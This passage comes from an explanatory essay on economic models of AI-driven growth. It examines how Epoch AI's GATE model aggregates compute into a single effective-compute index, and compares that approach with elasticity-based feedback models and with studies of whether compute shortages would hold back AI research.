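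If chip prices had been lower and firms had bought the same number of chips, compute's share of output would have been smaller. The estimated number of automated tasks would also have been lower, although the computers were doing the same work. The error would shrink as automation progressed. Epoch AI puts the starting share of automated tasks between 5% and 20%. Halfway to full automation on GATE's scale, AI can do 52.5% of tasks with the lower starting value and 60% with the higher one, and both reach 100% at the same amount of compute.

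Davidson weights cognitive tasks by their economic value in 2020. This gives a meaning to the claim that AI can do "20% of tasks" when the tasks have nothing else in common, much as prices let economists add up lorries and looms. On Davidson's rough figures, people earned about half of the world's $100 trillion output, so AI that could do a fifth of this work would be worth about $10 trillion a year.

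The weights depend on wages, however. Suppose an economy pays $1 trillion for translation and $4 trillion for all other cognitive work. AI that can only translate then counts as doing 20% of tasks. If translators had earned half as much, the same AI would count as doing 11%. Davidson keeps the 2020 weights fixed, which is sensible because the share of income going to a task tends to fall once AI automates it. But 2020 wages become a less useful guide as AI changes which work is scarce. Some models similarly use spending shares to weight compute against researchers' labour.

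### From output per FLOP to a rate of return

As with Swan's Meccano sets, even a perfect physical measure of compute would not alone give the rate of profit, which also depends on the price of a chip. Multiplying the extra output from one more FLOP by the number of operations a chip performs in a year gives only the chip's rental, which is what a firm would pay to use it for that year. The owner's return also depends heavily on how fast the chip's price is falling.

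As an illustration, take a chip that performs 3 × 10²² operations a year. Each 10¹⁸ operations add 60 cents to output after running costs, so its rental is $18,000. The chip has a 30% chance of failing during the year, in which case it is worth nothing at the end. For simplicity, a chip that fails still earns the full year's rental. The owner's expected return is

return = (rental + expected value of the chip after a year) / price today − 1

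| Price today | Fall in price over the year | Rental | Expected value after a year | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | none | $18,000 | $21,000 | 30% |
| $30,000 | 20% | $18,000 | $16,800 | 16% |
| $30,000 | 40% | $18,000 | $12,600 | 2% |
| $40,000 | 20% | $18,000 | $22,400 | 1% |

The return ranges from 1% to 30%, even though the chip does the same work in every row and each operation adds the same amount to output.

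In a competitive rental market, the rental on a machine has to cover interest, physical decay and the loss of value as better machines arrive. Whelan derives such a formula for computers. It gives the rental if the interest rate is known, or the rate of return if the rental is known. Both calculations also require the machine's current price and a forecast of how much that price will fall. The forecast depends on future chips, future demand and future interest rates, none of which appears in a count of present capacity.

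### A forecast without a theory of profit

*GATE* does not calculate a rate of return for chip owners. A planner makes the decisions in the model instead of a market, so it cannot produce prices, wages or interest rates. Epoch AI lists this as a limitation.

The planner's choices still imply an interest rate. GATE values future consumption less than present consumption, and values extra consumption less when people are richer. In growth models of this kind, the standard formula is

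implied interest rate = discount rate + η × growth rate of consumption per person

where η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. GATE's defaults are a discount rate of 5% and an η of 1.45. If consumption per person grows by 3% a year, the implied rate is about 9%. If it grows by 20% a year, which could happen during rapid automation, the rate is 34%. At that rate, with constant chip prices, the earlier calculation for a five-year model would put 31% of operations into training, compared with 43% at 10% interest. Total operations would be about 8% above the minimum. That is a substantial change in how developers use compute, but a small one beside the many orders of magnitude over which GATE's compute grows.

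A model can forecast output without explaining profit. Robinson's circularity objection, which Cohen and Harcourt also quote from the economist Piero Sraffa, applies to theories that explain the interest rate by the quantity of capital. It has much less force against a forecast that takes investment as given and estimates how much an economy with a certain number of chips could produce. Robert Solow, who defended simple production functions in the same dispute, accepted that adding up unlike capital goods was strictly valid only in very special cases, but argued that such models captured the main features of growth well enough to be useful in empirical work.

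Epoch AI has a similarly limited aim for GATE, which it recommends for its broad dynamics rather than its numbers. For this purpose, a physical measure of compute has an advantage over a money total because interest rates cannot revalue it.

The defence is weaker when a model also has to predict investment. Companies decide how many chips to buy by comparing the expected return with the cost of borrowing, and the table shows how sensitive that return is to expected prices. GATE's planner instead aims for the best outcome for everyone, which is one reason it invests far more in AI than real companies do. Epoch AI would like to see versions of the model with markets. These would help explain investment and let researchers check the model against actual wages and interest rates, which can respond to expected automation before it has much effect on output.

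## Models that keep several kinds of compute apart

*GATE* predicts very fast growth from a single stock of effective compute, so errors in measuring that stock could undermine the prediction. Other models find that AI could make growth accelerate, but they don't add up all the world's compute. Some treat the compute used to train models, test new ideas and do research work as separate quantities. These models avoid some of the problems of a single total, although they rely on prices again when they combine different research inputs.

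### What explosive growth requires

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed the arguments that AI could raise world economic growth above 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. One argument starts from the fact that an economy can use its output to build more machines but cannot quickly produce more workers. If AI could do most human work, firms could expand their workforce by investing, and the extra output would pay for further investment.

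In the simplest version, output is

Y = A × K^β

where K is capital, including the computers that do people's work, and A is the level of technology. Research spending raises A, but each advance makes the next one harder. Growth then keeps accelerating if

λ/φ + β > 1

where λ is how strongly progress responds to research spending and φ is how quickly progress gets harder. If doubling every factory and every AI worker doubles output, β is 1. An estimate for the US economy puts λ/φ at about 0.32, so the condition holds for any β above 0.68.

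K is still a total, but the argument does not depend on its unit. If an economy doubles every kind of capital, K doubles in any unit, whether dollars or operations. The argument requires a substitute for labour that investment can increase, and increasing returns, so that doubling all inputs, including research, more than doubles output.

Erdil and Besiroglu also show that growth could exceed 30% a year without increasing returns if AI workers were cheap enough. In this version, technology stays constant and an AI worker must cost less than

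$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the economy saves. Operations enter only through the estimate of this cost. At 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per year per dollar, matching a rough estimate of the human brain's computing power costs about $15,000, and a saving rate of 20% is enough. Counting in H100s would give the same answer, because one chip with an H100's rated speed matches the brain estimate and costs $15,000 at that price. But the answer would change if chips did less useful work than their ratings imply. If each AI worker needed two such chips, the economy would have to save 32% of its output, and if each needed ten, it would have to save everything.

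A review of *GATE* published by Epoch AI questions whether AI workers accumulate. An AI worker is a running copy of a model, which its owner can start or stop at any time. The reviewer argues that algorithms, software and specialised hardware accumulate instead. This is a reason to model them separately, since algorithms, unlike hardware, are non-rival.

### Feedback loops without a compute total

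Cunningham and colleagues model self-improving AI as a set of links between quantities. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%.

In their basic model, A is algorithmic efficiency, and three elasticities decide the outcome:

- e₁ is the effect of A on the yearly improvement in A, with AI capability unchanged. It is below 1 if improvements get harder to find.
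- e₂ is the effect of A on AI capability.
- e₃ is the effect of AI capability on the yearly improvement in A.

A change in A can affect later improvements directly, through e₁, or by way of AI capability, through e₂ and then e₃. The strength of a loop with several links is the product of its elasticities, and the total effect is the sum over all loops. Progress accelerates if

e₁ + e₂ × e₃ > 1

Suppose e₁ is 0.4, e₂ is 0.5 and e₃ is 1. The total is 0.9, so when A doubles, the yearly improvement rises only 1.87-fold and the percentage growth rate falls by 7%. If e₃ were 1.4 instead, the total would be 1.1, and each doubling of A would raise the yearly improvement 2.14-fold and the growth rate by 7%.

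The condition doesn't include the quantity of compute, because the model holds it fixed. But compute still affects the elasticities. With too little experimental compute, researchers may be unable to test all the ideas that a more capable AI suggests, which would lower e₃. Too little inference compute would limit how much research the AI can do. Too little training compute could lower e₂, if new algorithms only help in larger training runs. Progress could therefore accelerate at first and then slow down as one kind of compute runs short, even if the company has plenty of compute in total.

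In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord points out that growth can keep accelerating without AI capability becoming infinite at a finite date, although in many models of this kind it does become infinite. If the yearly improvement equals A × log A, for example, the total elasticity is always above 1, but A stays finite at every date. Ord also shows that capability could become infinite in a finite time only if the time taken by each pass through the feedback loop shrank towards zero. An elasticity above 1 is therefore evidence of acceleration, but much weaker evidence of how far the acceleration would go.

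### Several stocks at once

Better AI can also bring in money for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues add five elasticities to represent this. Let y be the effect of AI capability on economic output, t and d the effects of training compute and data on capability, and x and k the effects of experimental and inference compute on the yearly improvement in algorithms. Progress accelerates if

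e₂e₃/(1 − e₁) + y(t + d) + e₂y(x + k)/(1 − e₁) > 1

The first term represents the loop through better algorithms, the second through spending on training compute and data, and the third through spending on research compute.

Progress slowed down with the first set of numbers above. If we keep those numbers and set t = 0.5, d = 0.3, x = 0.4, k = 0.2 and y = 0.1, the three terms are 0.83, 0.08 and 0.05. They add up to 0.96, so progress still slows down. If y is 0.2 instead, the total is 1.09, and reinvestment is enough to make progress accelerate.

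The formula adds x and k because the model assumes that a 1% rise in output raises investment in each kind of compute by 1%. A single total would lose nothing if all kinds of compute always grew in proportion, but companies can change the proportions quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. A model with one total could not be used to estimate how that change affected research.

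The condition is a special case of a result in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's model, research in one sector, such as software, makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. In one simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years.

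When a model has several stocks, the elasticities form a table. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a model with separate software efficiency indices for training and inference. The numbers below are made up.

| | Effect of 1% higher training efficiency | Effect of 1% higher inference efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| On yearly improvement in training efficiency | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| On yearly improvement in inference efficiency | 0.3% | 0.7% |

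Neither kind of efficiency could accelerate alone, because 0.7 is below 1. Their combined effect depends on the table's dominant eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the whole set of links reinforces itself. Progress accelerates if the eigenvalue is above 1, and here it is about 1.05, so the two kinds of efficiency accelerate together. If the 0.4 fell to 0.2, the eigenvalue would be 0.94 and progress would slow down. That link may well weaken in practice, since METR's AI agents soon ran out of cheap improvements when they spent more on speeding up NanoGPT.

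### More copies or better models

Effective compute also equates a more capable model with a larger number of copies of a weaker one, even though many mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, therefore separates software progress into capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of research work a unit of compute does on those tasks. The model includes only inference compute, so it cannot show whether a lack of training or experimental compute would limit research.

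Growth in inference compute and gains in AI capability can't replace each other for long. Tadepalli's estimate of how easily research tasks can substitute for one another implies that even unlimited inference compute would raise research capacity only about sixfold if AI can do half of the tasks, and about 370-fold if it can do nine-tenths. Greater capability also doesn't help much without enough compute. If a company's chips can do the work of three researchers for each human researcher it employs, automating every task raises its research capacity only fourfold.

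Progress accelerates only if the returns to research are above 1 for both efficiency and capability. For efficiency, the return is the number of times effective compute doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. For capability, it is the number of times the limit on research capacity doubles. Tadepalli estimates a return of 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52, and 3.45 for capability, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of simulations.

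A single index of effective compute would hide which kind of progress was too slow. Efficiency was the kind that progressed too slowly in 80% of this model's simulations, so further gains in capability would usually not have helped. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would also remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, compared with 24% for all the model's other inputs together.

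### Changing the unit and changing the weights

Elasticities do not depend on units, because they compare percentage changes. If a company's compute grows by 10%, it grows by 10% whether it is measured in FLOP per year, trillions of FLOP per second or H100s.

The same is true of the scale for AI capability, which has no natural unit. The 15% threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated assumes that a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to Epoch AI's capability index. If Epoch AI multiplied every score by ten, a 1% rise in efficiency would add 0.65 points, and the threshold would fall to 1.5% per point. The product of the two effects, which determines whether progress accelerates, would not change. Tadepalli similarly finds that when a technology level has no units, data cannot identify its separate elasticities but can identify the ratios that determine acceleration.

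Changing the relative weights of different chips, however, can change the measured growth rate of compute. In the earlier example of a stock of H100s and GB300s, compute grew 2.6-fold in a year if a GB300 counted as 2.5 H100s, but 4.6-fold if it counted as 25. If output doubled that year only because of the extra compute, the elasticity of output with respect to compute would be 0.73 with the first weight and 0.45 with the second.

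The wrong weight can also make a constant elasticity appear to change. If the company kept adding GB300s, compute would grow 2.6-fold again the next year with the first weight, but its growth would slow to 3.0-fold with the second. If output doubled again, the elasticity would still be 0.73 with the first weight, but would rise to 0.63 with the second. A researcher who used the second weight might conclude that compute had become more useful, when only the mix of chips had changed.

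Separating training, experimental and inference compute lets a modeller weight chips by rated speed for training and by measured performance for inference. Each category still contains different chips, so the problem of combining them into one measure remains.

### Spending shares as weights

When Cunningham and colleagues estimate their model, they combine researchers, experimental compute and inference compute into a single quantity called research effort, R. These inputs have no common physical unit, so they weight the growth of each one by its share of research spending:

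g_R = S_L × g_L + S_E × g_E + S_K × g_K

L stands for researchers, E for experimental compute and K for inference compute used in research. Each S is a share of spending, and each g is a logarithmic growth rate.

Suppose a company spends 50% of its research budget on staff, 40% on experimental compute and 10% on inference. Over a year it doubles its staff, triples its experimental compute and uses ten times as much inference. By this formula, research effort rises 2.8-fold. If the same amount of inference had cost three times as much, the shares would have been 42%, 33% and 25%, and research effort would have risen 3.4-fold. The company employs the same people and runs the same number of operations in both cases, so the difference in the measured growth of its inputs comes from prices.

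Using prices makes sense here because a company that wants to get the most from its budget buys each input until another dollar spent on any of them adds equally to research. If inference takes 10% of spending, 1% more inference then adds about 0.1% to research effort, so its spending share equals its elasticity. If the company would have bought the same amount at triple the price, inference must have been more useful to it than the lower price indicated.

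This reasoning assumes that the company knows roughly how useful each input is and can buy as much as it wants at the going price. During a chip shortage, another dollar's worth of compute might be far more useful than another dollar's worth of staff time, so compute's spending share would understate its importance. If a company misjudges its inputs, the shares still reflect what it believed about them, but not necessarily how useful they were.

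The formula also assumes constant returns, so doubling every input doubles research effort. This is harmless because a separate elasticity converts research effort into better algorithms and can allow for diminishing returns at that step. A stronger assumption is that researchers and both kinds of compute affect progress only through their combined total. The shares are accurate only for small changes, so statisticians need to update them often when one input grows 100-fold in six months.

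Interest rates also affect measured research effort when a company owns its chips, because it has no yearly rental bill to use as their cost. Suppose a company spends $50 million a year on researchers and owns $100 million worth of chips, which lose 40% of their value each year. The chips cost $45 million a year at 5% interest and $50 million at 10%. If the company doubles its staff and triples its compute, measured research effort rises 2.42-fold at the lower rate and 2.45-fold at the higher one. The difference is small because chips lose value so quickly that interest makes up little of their yearly cost. Robinson's objection applies much more strongly to buildings and other capital that lasts for decades.

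Cunningham and colleagues did not have the spending shares. They assumed that research effort triples each year because the number of researchers and the total capacity of AI chips have both grown about threefold a year. When all inputs grow at the same rate, the shares do not affect how fast research effort grows. But inference for research has recently grown much faster. If inference had a 10% share and grew tenfold a year while the other inputs tripled, each point on the capability index would have to add 17% to research effort, rather than 15%, for progress to accelerate.

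### Whether a shortage of compute would hold back research

The choice of measure can also reverse a conclusion. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied whether AI companies could make up for a shortage of research compute with more researchers, human or AI.

The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers. If it is above 1, they are substitutes, and a large enough increase in researchers can make up for limited compute. If it is below 1, they are complements, and adding researchers raises research effort only up to a limit. Suppose compute and researchers start out equally important and a company gets 100 times as many researchers with the same compute. With an elasticity of 2.58, research effort rises about 35-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, it less than doubles, and with an elasticity of 0, it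 does not rise.

Whitfill and Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how much more compute per researcher the companies used as compute became cheaper relative to wages. When they measured research compute in raw operations, they estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes.

They then measured research compute as the number of experiments the company could afford to run at the scale of its main training runs. This measure is better if useful experiments need to grow with the models that companies train. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers doesn't help without more experiments.

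A made-up company with constant wages shows how the same history can support both conclusions.

| | At the start | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a unit of compute | $1 | 10 cents | falls by 90% |
| Research compute per researcher | 100 units | 10,000 units | 100-fold rise |
| Size of a main training run | 100 units | 10,000 units | 100-fold rise |
| Price of an experiment of that size | $100 | $1,000 | 10-fold rise |
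| Such experiments per researcher | 1 | 1 | none |

Measured in raw operations, compute became ten times cheaper and the company used 100 times as much of it per researcher, which implies an elasticity of 2. But experiments became ten times as expensive and the company did not replace any of them with researchers' time, so the elasticity measured in experiments is 0.

Both measures are physical, and neither adjusts for software. A software improvement that makes all training more efficient would not change the number of experiments, because it raises the effective compute of experiments and main training runs equally. The measures differ because the second divides compute by the size of a training run, which has grown enormously. If that size had stayed constant, the two measures would differ only in their units.

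Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different samples and assumptions.

| | Elasticity with raw compute | Elasticity with frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the pattern as similar throughout, but one change in how they calculated compute prices lowered the estimated elasticity of substitution to 0.89. A value below 1 implies that the inputs are weak complements, not substitutes.

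The data are too limited to settle the question, with only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Staff numbers include people who do no research, and many of the wages are estimates from job advertisements and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu also had to guess which chips each company used in some years. Most seriously, they had no series for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training compute. This assumption holds constant the number of frontier-sized experiments, one of the two inputs they wanted to study. They warn that the second estimate could therefore be badly wrong.

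The first estimate has better data behind it, but taking the size of training runs into account completely changed the result. That should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

Chan and colleagues also consider the evidence mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in very large models, but they already let researchers make some useful predictions. If AI became much better at these predictions, each unit of experimental compute would be worth more. Whitfill and Wu assume in their second measure that this skill stays constant.

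### The case for a single index

An appendix to *GATE* defends effective compute mainly on its record of predicting AI progress. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that computer vision systems had 1.6 million times less processing power than the part of the human brain that handles vision. At the pace of Moore's law, computers would close that gap by about 2016, roughly when computer vision became impressive. Later research on scaling showed that simple formulas based on a language model's size and training data can predict its performance well. Epoch AI also notes that Anthropic has used effective compute in its safety policy, so the idea is useful to people who build AI.

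This is good evidence that compute should be in the model, but weaker evidence for combining all compute into a single total. The scaling research concerns training compute, so it cannot show how many experiments or running copies are worth one training run, and neither can one successful forecast about computer vision.

A single index also makes a model easier to solve and explain. *GATE*'s planner makes five independent choices for each simulated year, typically over 160 years, so solving the model means finding the best values for 800 numbers. Adding experimental compute as a third use would raise this to 960, which is not a serious obstacle. Deciding how experiments affect software progress would be harder, because there is little data.

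Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, another published review of GATE, criticises how the model handles different kinds of compute. The reviewer could not find any treatment of compute for research experiments, and thought that companies used more compute for research than for training or useful inference. The reviewer also asked whether including inference compute changed the results. In GATE, inference compute matters most once AI can do every task, because tasks that only people can do no longer limit output.

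The reviewer who questioned the idea of accumulating workers was more favourable, praising Epoch AI for modelling hardware and software progress differently. The reviewer also argued that economists have to start somewhere, and that definite formulas give them something to argue about. But the reviewer wanted a clearer explanation of why more training should reduce the inference needed for a task, since the largest models usually cost the most per token. A larger model might need fewer tokens, but GATE does not make this explicit.

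A single index of compute is a reasonable choice for a long-run model in which every kind of compute grows by many orders of magnitude in roughly fixed proportions. But whether AI research will accelerate while the number of chips stays fixed depends on which kind of compute runs short, so a single index is poorly suited to predicting that.

### What separate stocks would require

Modeling each stock separately requires more parameters than anyone has yet measured. A model with five stocks (algorithms, data and three kinds of compute) has 25 elasticities. Cunningham and colleagues reduce these to the eight in their formula by assuming, for example, that investment in every kind of compute responds equally to output. They have almost no evidence for one of the most important of these, the effect of AI capability on research effort.

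AI companies hold most of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish their yearly spending on researchers, experimental compute and inference for research, along with the prices they pay. Spending alone would not be enough, because wages and compute prices move very differently and no existing price index combines them for AI research. Cunningham and colleagues also ask for the training compute of models released since 2024 and for measurements of algorithmic efficiency at several scales.

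Experiments could show how well researchers can replace compute. A company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute, then compare their progress. This would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents in place of some staff. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

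But doubling may be too small a change for such a survey. If researchers and compute are equally important, doubling only the researchers raises research effort by 47% when the elasticity of substitution is 2.58 and by 33% when it is 0.5. Managers could easily confuse the two. Ten times as many researchers would multiply research effort by 4.6 in the first case but only by 1.8 in the second.

Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems. Companies may be reluctant to publish these figures because the figures could help competitors, but under the proposal they could report to governments and outside auditors instead.
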